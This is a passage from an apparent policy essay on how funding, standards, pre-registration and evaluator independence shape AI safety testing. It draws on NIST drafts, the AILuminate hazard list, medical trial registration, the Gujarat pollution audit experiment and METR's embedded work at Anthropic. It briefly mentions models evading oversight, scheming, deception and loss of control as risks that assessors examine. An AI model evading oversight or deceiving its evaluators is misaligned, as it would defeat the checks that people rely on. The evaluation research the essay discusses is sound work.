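The request about marginal risk affects results most directly. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 25% with last year's AI model and 30% with a new one. The new model adds ten percentage points compared with the search engine but only five compared with the older model. Ten successive models could raise the success rate from 20% to 70% even if each added only five points to the one before. The Forum asks for comparison with "other available applications and resources", which could mean either baseline. Measuring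 marginal risk is still sensible, because a test that ignores what people can find online will count publicly available information as risk added by the model. A standard would need to set the baseline and specify when it may change.

NIST has not yet published a draft that would show which requests it accepted. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline, already put specific methods in an appendix because they were changing so quickly. In July 2026, NIST still listed the document as an outline and said that it would "not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). If the Forum's methods appear in the appendix, it will be harder to tell how much its letter contributed because NIST had already planned to include one.

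NIST has moved faster on other documents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations build assessments around their own objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which uses the administration's term "SI" for AI, opened another draft for comment in November. Uplift studies are one way to measure marginal risk. This overlap is weak evidence of the Forum's influence, though, because Anthropic was already offering to fund uplift trials in 2024.

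The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also commented on the outline, supporting industry-led standards. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts open AI models, argued that evaluation is broader than NIST's categories and should include studies of real-world impact. NIST plans to send its text to the American committee that deals with the ISO subcommittee, and expects to have no more say after that than any other contributor.

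If the final standard lets each organisation set its own objectives, it will contain no risk taxonomy that could conflict with a funder's. The funder will then supply the taxonomy, and the evaluator can truthfully say that the test followed the standard.

Governments also pass guidance to each other. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on an earlier NIST document. The network's ten members include the EU, the UK, Japan and Kenya. The guide suggests that most evaluators begin with a survey of public benchmarks, which makes them more likely to test risks that already have benchmarks. It also warns that automatic scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, and recommends checking a sample against human judgement.

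### Europe's committee on AI standards

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing those standards. Its work mostly concerns systems for uses such as hiring and credit, so it overlaps little with the EU Code of Practice and its four named risks.

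The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of the committee in early 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten came from civil society. These figures show who helps write the definitions more than who can block a standard, because experts draft the text but national standards bodies vote on it. EU law also requires CEN and CENELEC to make it easier for consumer, environmental and workers' groups to take part, though these groups can only comment on a draft and can't vote it down.

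The tobacco committee also had national votes, but they did little to limit the industry's influence when most of the people who understood the method worked for the industry. JTC 21 is probably in a better position, because its companies both sell and buy AI systems and many of them compete. Researchers could better test these companies' influence by following particular clauses through successive drafts and recording whose comments changed them.

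### The AILuminate hazard list

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, is best known for benchmarks of computing speed. In April 2024, its AI safety working group published a list of 13 chatbot hazards, including violent crime, hate, privacy and elections, with tests for seven of them. The group's leaders came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. Joaquin Vanschoren, the leader from Eindhoven, later wrote the European Commission's study of safety benchmarks.

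Meta, a member of MLCommons, soon adopted the list for Llama Guard, a free AI model that many developers use to classify text as safe or unsafe. The first version of the benchmark used Llama Guard to score answers. Meta released Llama Guard 2 the same month, with 11 categories based on the MLCommons list. Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024 with all 13 MLCommons categories, plus one for the misuse of tools that run code. MLCommons dropped elections from the list and launched the full benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024 with 12 hazards.

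A developer can therefore filter a chatbot's answers with Llama Guard and test the result with AILuminate, using nearly the same definitions both times. A model that passes has probably become safer in the listed ways, but both the filter and the test can miss a harm that the list omits. The listed hazards concern what a chatbot tells a user, so neither tool would reveal a model that tries to evade its developer's oversight. A public list could spread without a funder, as with the benchmarks that borrowed from usage policies.

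### Common methods and the limits of case histories

The cigarette companies' argument for a common method was self-interested but partly right. If each company chose its own smoking machine, nobody could compare brands. The same holds for AI models, and the International Network's guide says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria when they compare outputs. But a common method helps only if a better score goes with a better result outside the test. Researchers could eventually check this for cigarettes with blood tests and death rates. They may have nothing similar for rare AI harms, which is a reason to run a second, differently designed test beside the standard one, as Canada did for cigarettes.

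Standards can also expose a developer's private framework to outside criticism. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares such frameworks with international risk management standards and looks for ways each could strengthen the other. It lists "predefined frontier risks" as a feature of the frameworks. A committee that includes consumer groups, insurers and rival developers might ask why those risks were chosen over others, while a contractor hired to test for them has little reason to ask.

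Case histories can show how an author influences a measure. The Marlboro memo connects a company's aim, a change in method and a lower score, which no correlation between funding and results could do. But case histories can't show how often this happens. The cigarette test is famous because it failed and because lawsuits exposed the companies' files, while thousands of standards written mainly by industry may work well. To estimate how often authors influence measures this way, researchers would need to pick measurement standards at random, record who drafted each one, and check whether products that improved on the test also improved in use.

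## Pre-registration: what it has changed in medicine and could change in AI evaluation

Standards set a test method for a whole industry. Researchers can also commit to a method for a single study by pre-registering it, which means publishing or depositing its question, measures and analysis plan before they know the results.

The main American register of medical trials is ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that opened in 2000. Each entry gives a trial's purpose, design and eligibility rules, and lists the outcomes the researchers will measure. It also identifies the primary outcome, the one used to judge whether the treatment worked. Psychologists often use a general register such as the Open Science Framework, which dates the plan and can keep it hidden until the researchers release it.

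Naming one outcome in advance makes a false positive less likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes that each have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers have to judge the drug on one outcome they named beforehand, the chance of a false positive is 5%.

A registered report goes further than an ordinary registration. Researchers send their plan to a journal, reviewers criticise it while it can still change, and the journal agrees, before anybody has results, to publish the study. With an ordinary registration, a journal can still reject the finished paper because the result is dull.

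### Results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. A significant benefit on the primary outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 trials (57%) published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

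Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the data, the later success rate could have looked much like the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked other explanations. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, so tougher comparison drugs don't explain the fall. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favorable results more common. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Routine heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the Institute had become more involved in designing trials.

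The outcomes that trials measured had changed too. About half of the early trials judged a treatment by a surrogate such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. But among the trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

Timing is a bigger problem for the case that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, some from as early as 1991, so the registry could hardly have recorded most of their outcomes before they began. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, so registration may still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes late. They say their study can't establish cause. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials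 and Smaller Trials* reports a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. It's hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time, and Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports suffer less from publication bias, false positives or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, since they know that a null result will still be published, so the format itself may not account for the whole gap.

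### Outcomes that change anyway

A registration does little good unless somebody compares it with the published report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Each of the 67 trials took one to seven hours to check. All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting guidance, which allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change.

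The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each report also included 5.4 outcomes that were not in the plan and not disclosed as additions. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about every trial with a discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
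| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* replied that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although both journals had published unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* editors added that readers could compare the documents themselves. *JAMA*'s editors considered errors in a register the responsibility of the people who run it. The *Annals* editors objected that a plan can be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They are right that plans can be wrong, but Goldacre and colleagues had counted every openly declared change as correct reporting.

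Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better, so the 58 letters are a count of broken rules, not of misleading conclusions. The plans were also sometimes inconsistent. One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registers and a protocol from the same period.

### What recent AI studies fixed in advance

Trials of how AI affects people can borrow the medical model almost unchanged. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not significant.

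The researchers registered the trial before participants began, then registered a detailed statistical plan while it was running. Some of the design still changed.

| Part of the study | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Completing all three core tasks | No change |
| First task | A strict standard of accuracy to move on | An easier milestone from day 2 |
| Virus task | A fixed yield | One fifth of that yield, set after the study ended |
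| Statistical test | One suited to large numbers of successes | One suited to small numbers |
| AI models | Those available in June 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August |
| Analysis of all five tasks together | Not planned | Added after the results |

The new virus threshold is the change most open to suspicion, but the researchers set it before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favor one group. The combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If someone quotes the 1.4 to raise alarm, or the main outcome to reassure, readers can check which of the two the researchers had committed to in advance.

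Registration didn't make the main result informative, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) registered their analysis for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* before collecting any outcome data, and they list six departures from it. In one, they compared the people a chatbot had covertly tried to persuade with a larger control group than the registered one, and they reported the results for both control groups.

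When researchers test models without human participants, "registered" can mean several things. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) required a new registration for any change to the requests, the scoring or the order of calls, but the paper still reports two exceptions that were more than mechanical. For *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), the researchers put each analysis in a dated file in their own code repository. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) used a similar method and states that nobody filed the plan with an outside register. An outside register is better evidence because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history.

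A vague plan also lets researchers choose their analyses later. The registration for *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) mentioned significance tests without naming any, so the researchers picked three after collecting the data. They label those results exploratory.

### A sample registration for a model test

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that agreed with each other and present them as a robustness check.

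Published results often don't give enough detail to detect this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations it examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version, the full prompts, the scorer's instructions, the treatment of refusals and a history of pilot runs.

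Other proposals concern how to interpret results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a long-term goal of defining in advance which results count as above each threshold.

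The invented registration below is for a test of hacking ability. Its 10% threshold follows an example in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact version, with safeguards off. The evaluator has not yet had access to it. |
| Construct | Ability to move through a company's network and disable a server without human help |
| Tasks | 100 simulated networks for the test and 30 others for practice |
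| Drawing out ability | Two engineers spend ten days improving prompts and tools on the practice networks. The setup that does best there takes the test, with one attempt per network. |
| Scorer | A program checks whether the server still works. The evaluator may exclude a network only if it is also broken for a human tester. |
| Threshold | A 10% success rate. The model counts as below this only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 10%. |
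| Publishing | The evaluator publishes the score and every change to the plan within 60 days, whatever the result and whether or not the developer releases the model. The tasks stay secret. |

With 100 networks, the model counts as below the threshold if it succeeds on four or fewer. If it succeeds on seven, a developer with no registered rule could point out that 7% is below the 10% threshold and call the model safe. Under the registered rule, the test has not ruled out a dangerous level of ability, because the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%.

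The entry on elicitation sets a minimum effort so that evaluators don't underestimate what a model can do. It also keeps the tuning tasks separate from the test tasks, because tuning on the test tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. The AI Security Institute separates them for the same reason.

### Changing models, secret tasks and exploration

Developers can update a model in the middle of a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the version, which keeps the comparison consistent, but the result may then apply to an obsolete model. Hong and colleagues added new models as they came out, so their trial measured the effect of access to the best available AI rather than the effect of any one system. Either choice is reasonable if the plan states it. Vaccaro also allows staged plans, with rules such as switching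 to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

Evaluators are often short of time. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase evaluation protocol with registration at the end of planning, but describes it as poorly suited to very tight deadlines. An evaluator can get around this by writing a standing plan before the model arrives and reusing it for each new model. The paper also notes that the AI Security Institute has used pre-registration to speed up its work.

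Evaluators who need to keep their tasks secret must deposit their plans privately, which both *PREP-Eval* and *STREAM* allow. The evaluator can give the full plan to a trusted third party and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator could still deposit several plans and later reveal only the one that fits the results, so the third party should publish how many plans each evaluator has deposited for each model.

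Model tests are also so cheap that a researcher could run the whole study one night and register it the next morning. The economist John Horton and colleagues have doubted the value of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer discourages people from trying setups until one works. Unreleased models allow a partial check, because the developer knows when it first gave the evaluator access, and anyone can compare that date with the plan's date. This doesn't help when developers test their own models.

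Exploratory testing is harder to pre-register because red teamers don't know in advance what they will find. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should collect many measurements and observe how people use AI, instead of testing for uplift with a single yes-or-no question. Researchers can do that, label the findings exploratory, and then test the surprising ones on new tasks under a registered plan. They could also register how long the exploration will last and promise to report whatever they find.

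### A well-registered study of a narrow list

Pre-registration limits what people can change after they see results, so it helps mainly with result bias and the later stages of operationalisation. It does very little about scope, because the funder has usually chosen the risk before anyone writes a plan to register.

If a funder's list leaves out emotional dependence on chatbots, ten perfectly registered studies of hacking will reveal nothing about it.

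The laboratory trial shows the limits of registration. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues consulted funders about aspects of the design but gave them no authority over it. The registration is good evidence that nobody changed the main outcome to please the funders, but it can't show what else the researchers might have studied with eight weeks, 153 people and different funders.

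Vaccaro suggests that funding agencies consider making registration a condition of a grant. This could narrow the field slightly, because if funders accept only plans with fixed tasks and numerical thresholds, evaluators have another reason to stay with harms that are easy to measure. Funders could avoid this by accepting registered exploratory work on the same terms.

Registered reports offer a little more protection, since reviewers can question a definition before the evaluator collects data. For example, they might ask why a manipulation test covers only short conversations. But by then the evaluator has a grant to study manipulation and can't easily switch to another risk.

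Carro and colleagues observe that developers say very little in their reports on new models about why they tested some behaviours and not others. *PREP-Eval* asks evaluators to justify their targets, which would help, but an evaluator can truthfully answer that the funder asked for them, so the funder has to explain the choice.

### Registering what the funder turned down

When a funder opens a call, it could also deposit a public list of the risks it considered and left out, with a reason for each. When it awards the money, it could deposit a short description of every proposal it declined.

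If a funder published its reasons for leaving out a risk, outsiders could check them later. "No good test exists" would stop being true once someone built one. Another reason might be that a different funder covers the risk. The AI Security Institute, for example, chooses areas partly to avoid duplicating work elsewhere. Outsiders could easily check that reason against other funders' records, and three funders that each gave it for the same risk might discover that nobody was covering it.

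Declined proposals would help to separate a funder's preferences from those of its applicants. In this invented example, two funders make identical grants.

| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking proposals received | 30 | 30 |
| Hacking proposals funded | 6 | 6 |
| Dependence proposals received | 0 | 15 |
| Dependence proposals funded | 0 | 0 |

Funder B accepted 20% of the hacking proposals. If each dependence proposal had the same chance, B would have declined all 15 about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁵). The dependence proposals may have been worse, so to check this, outside reviewers would need to rate a sample of both kinds without knowing which had been funded. If B still funded hacking proposals more often than dependence proposals of similar quality, that would be direct evidence of a scope effect.

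Funder A's record is harder to interpret. Researchers may have had no interest in dependence, or they may have read the call and decided that a proposal to study it would be a waste of time. To find out, A could ask every applicant what they would test if the call had no list of risks. A third party should hold the answers until A has made its funding decisions, because otherwise applicants would write what they thought A wanted to read.

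Applicants may not want competitors to see their ideas, and a few proposals could describe dangerous methods. A funder could publish only one sentence about each proposal, after a year's delay, and leave the full text with the third party. Outsiders would need access to that text, because a funder that sorts declined proposals by its own taxonomy will put the most unfamiliar ones under "other". Somebody would also have to pay for the checking, which took Goldacre and colleagues up to seven hours per trial. Even complete records would miss any risk that no funder had considered and no applicant had proposed to evaluate.

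## Separating payment from the choice of evaluator

A registered plan doesn't stop a developer from hiring an evaluator it expects to be lenient. One remedy is to have somebody else choose the evaluator and pay the fee. The proposed assignment board for credit ratings would have taken the choice away from American bond issuers, but it was never created. A pollution regulator in India tried this remedy in a randomised experiment.

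### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system the experiment covered, the factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm can lose its certification for a false report and can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

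Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all told them the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four parts:

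- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

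Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the two groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
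| Readings for airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

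Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at factories where the pool paid them than at factories that had hired them directly. Because the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the improvement can't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The result also partly reflects a few very dirty factories in the other group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those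 factories had long records of violations.

### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. A factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no spot checks, and an auditor who wanted repeat business would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random. The Gujarat results are therefore not evidence that the central pool would work by itself. Accuracy pay has some separate evidence, since reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but this is weaker than the main result because it compares one year with the next.

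Because research funds supplied the money in the pool, the experiment doesn't show whether factories would pay into such a pool or what they would do to gain control of it. The reform also didn't persuade more factories to take part. About three in ten filed no audit under either system, though some of these had closed or were not eligible.

The regulator chose what to measure under both systems. Auditors reported on a fixed set of pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, airborne particles and suspended solids in waste water. Chromium, which some textile dyes contain, was not in the set. The colleges checked the same pollutants at the same places, so an honest auditor and an honest checker would both have missed a chromium leak. The experiment is strong evidence that changing who hires and pays auditors can reduce result bias, but it didn't test a change in scope.

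### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

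Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR is funded by donations and refuses any made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. This goes further than the Gujarat reform on payment, because Anthropic has no fee to withhold. But Anthropic still chose METR and controls its access.

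In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

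METR's first results give some reason to think it can disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This finding was awkward for Anthropic, but much less damaging than one that should stop a release.

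Anthropic had defined both the section and the threshold that METR reviewed. METR's companion study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving also relied on Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index. On that index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An evaluator that takes no money can therefore still end up using a developer's categories and measures, because it needs them to check the developer's claims.

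METR has its own priorities. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set out a plan to regularly assess whether the AI industry poses a significant near-term risk from loss of control, and asked donors for about $5 million for each main area of work. It tried this out in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose the risk and assessed all four companies for it. Donor funding let METR make that choice, but its donors are supporting work on loss of control. Somebody worried about emotional dependence on chatbots would need a different evaluator with different donors.

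### What a developer can remove

The most serious restriction on METR's work at Anthropic is on what METR can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

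Redactions mattered much less in the earlier study of four companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The studies' different subjects probably explain some of the difference, since the pace of a company's research is a closely guarded commercial secret.

Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold details that people could misuse, such as biological or cyber datasets. The AI Security Institute includes this advice in its summary of work by national institutes. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding information concerns competitors, and information that helps a competitor may not help a terrorist. In Gujarat, the regulator received the auditor's readings even though the public might not have. An AI company could likewise give a government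 the full report and publish a redacted one. Officials could then judge whether the redactions hid a weak argument, which an outside reader can't do.

### OpenAI's assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's policy of refusing money from AI companies should apply at OpenAI too.

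Having four assessors reduces the damage that a single friendly or mistaken one can do, and their methods are quite different. The range of risks they examine will depend on what OpenAI agrees to. For an earlier model, GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of autonomy over long tasks, scheming, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. It regarded all of these as key risks, and the results supplemented the tests in its Preparedness Framework.

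Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessment in much the same way. Developers first assess what a model can do and then whether their safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can support either stage by confirming a developer's claim or applying an independent method. Both are useful, but they start from risks the developer has already decided to assess.

### Auditors under the White House accord

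Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety, on 29 September 2026, an event covered by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to do the following:

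| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. A company that hires its own auditor is in the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old system, but it faces less pressure to respond to a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and it had disconnected about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment. That power probably explains why more accurate reports led to less pollution. Under a voluntary accord, a damaging audit might lead only to bad publicity.

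The order of the deadlines could also affect scope. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If an auditor checks a company against that company's own standards, the company will have both set the criteria and paid the auditor. If the auditor helps to write the standards, it may hesitate to criticise them later.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. The work includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

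Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to do without Anthropic's business, but Faculty, the part of Accenture that leads the partnership, might find that harder. Accenture also earns money by helping organisations use AI, which gives it some reason to avoid findings that would frighten its clients.

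### Why a fixed fee isn't enough

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, published conditions for independent evaluation in 2025. The conditions cover access, pay that doesn't depend on results, and recusal of people with conflicts of interest. These are sensible minimum conditions. Even a competent evaluator can miss a dangerous ability without enough access.

A promise to pay an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds is weak protection by itself, because the developer can keep the promise and still hire someone else next time if the results are unfavorable.

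Random assignment would largely remove that threat, but would be harder to arrange in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year, all certified to take the same standard measurements. Few groups can test whether a model helps with virology, and it would be pointless to assign that job to a group that specialises in deception, so an assignment office would have to draw from the groups qualified for each risk. If only two groups qualified, developers would soon know both well, and neither group would have much to fear from losing a draw.

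Spot checks are harder to interpret in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same technology, so a large gap between their readings suggested carelessness or dishonesty. But two careful AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model because they define a harm differently, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell showed by comparing five scorers.

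Paying evaluators a bonus when their results match a checker's would spread the checker's definitions through the whole field. For example, a checker might always measure manipulation by the average change in people's opinions. An evaluator might think it matters more whether a few people change their minds drastically, but reporting that would risk its bonus, so it will probably switch to the average. As evaluators adopted the checker's measure, their growing agreement would look like progress.

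It would be safer to have the second group repeat the first group's method on the same model. This would catch invented or careless results without penalising an unusual definition. Reviewers could then debate the definition separately, with no money at stake.

### Who would write the list

Several proposals would loosen the tie between developers and the evaluators they pay. They differ in who would decide which risks to test.

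Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and supply the first money. The plan argues that philanthropic support has been too small and unpredictable for a growing field. If the fund also assigned evaluators, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with more work. But the founding companies would probably decide which risks to evaluate unless the fund's rules gave that job to someone else, and their existing frameworks concentrate on a narrow group of severe risks.

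A government could pay for public test infrastructure that many evaluators need, such as secure computers, software for testing agents and panels of human participants, and let evaluators bring their own questions. The EU's tender has one lot of this kind. The funder might not need to write a list of risks, but whoever allocates time on the equipment would still need some way to rank evaluators, and tests that suit the equipment would have an advantage.

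Another proposal would grade audits of leading AI developers by assurance level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. The grade would show how much confidence an audit deserves, but not which risks it covered. Auditors would verify what developers claim about safety and security, and would compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. Developers and standards committees would therefore together decide which risks are audited. If a developer claimed nothing about emotional dependence and no standard required studying it, the developer could reach the top level without anyone having examined that risk.

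Governments, developers and evaluators from several countries could form an international consortium to pay for evaluations together. No single company or government could then easily punish an evaluator for bad news. The members would have to negotiate the list of risks to evaluate, which would probably favour risks they all already recognise, such as biological weapons. Disputed subjects such as political influence would be harder to include, because members disagree about what counts as harm. A mistake in the list would also affect every country that relied on it, and correcting it would require negotiating again.

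The first and last of these proposals best protect evaluators from pressure over results, but they could also narrow the range of subjects the most, because they replace many payers with one. At present, a group whose idea a developer rejects can try a foundation or a government, but if all the money goes through a single pool, a rejection there ends the project.

### One pool or several funders

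Suppose ten risks deserve study and there is enough money for 18 studies. If one funder lists six of the risks and pays for three studies of each, the other four go unstudied. If the money is instead divided among three funders that each list six risks and pay for one study of each, and their lists overlap but are not the same, more than six risks are studied.

| Arrangement | Risks with three studies | Risks with two | Risks with one | Risks with none |
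|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool, one list | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Three funders, different lists | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three funders, same list | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

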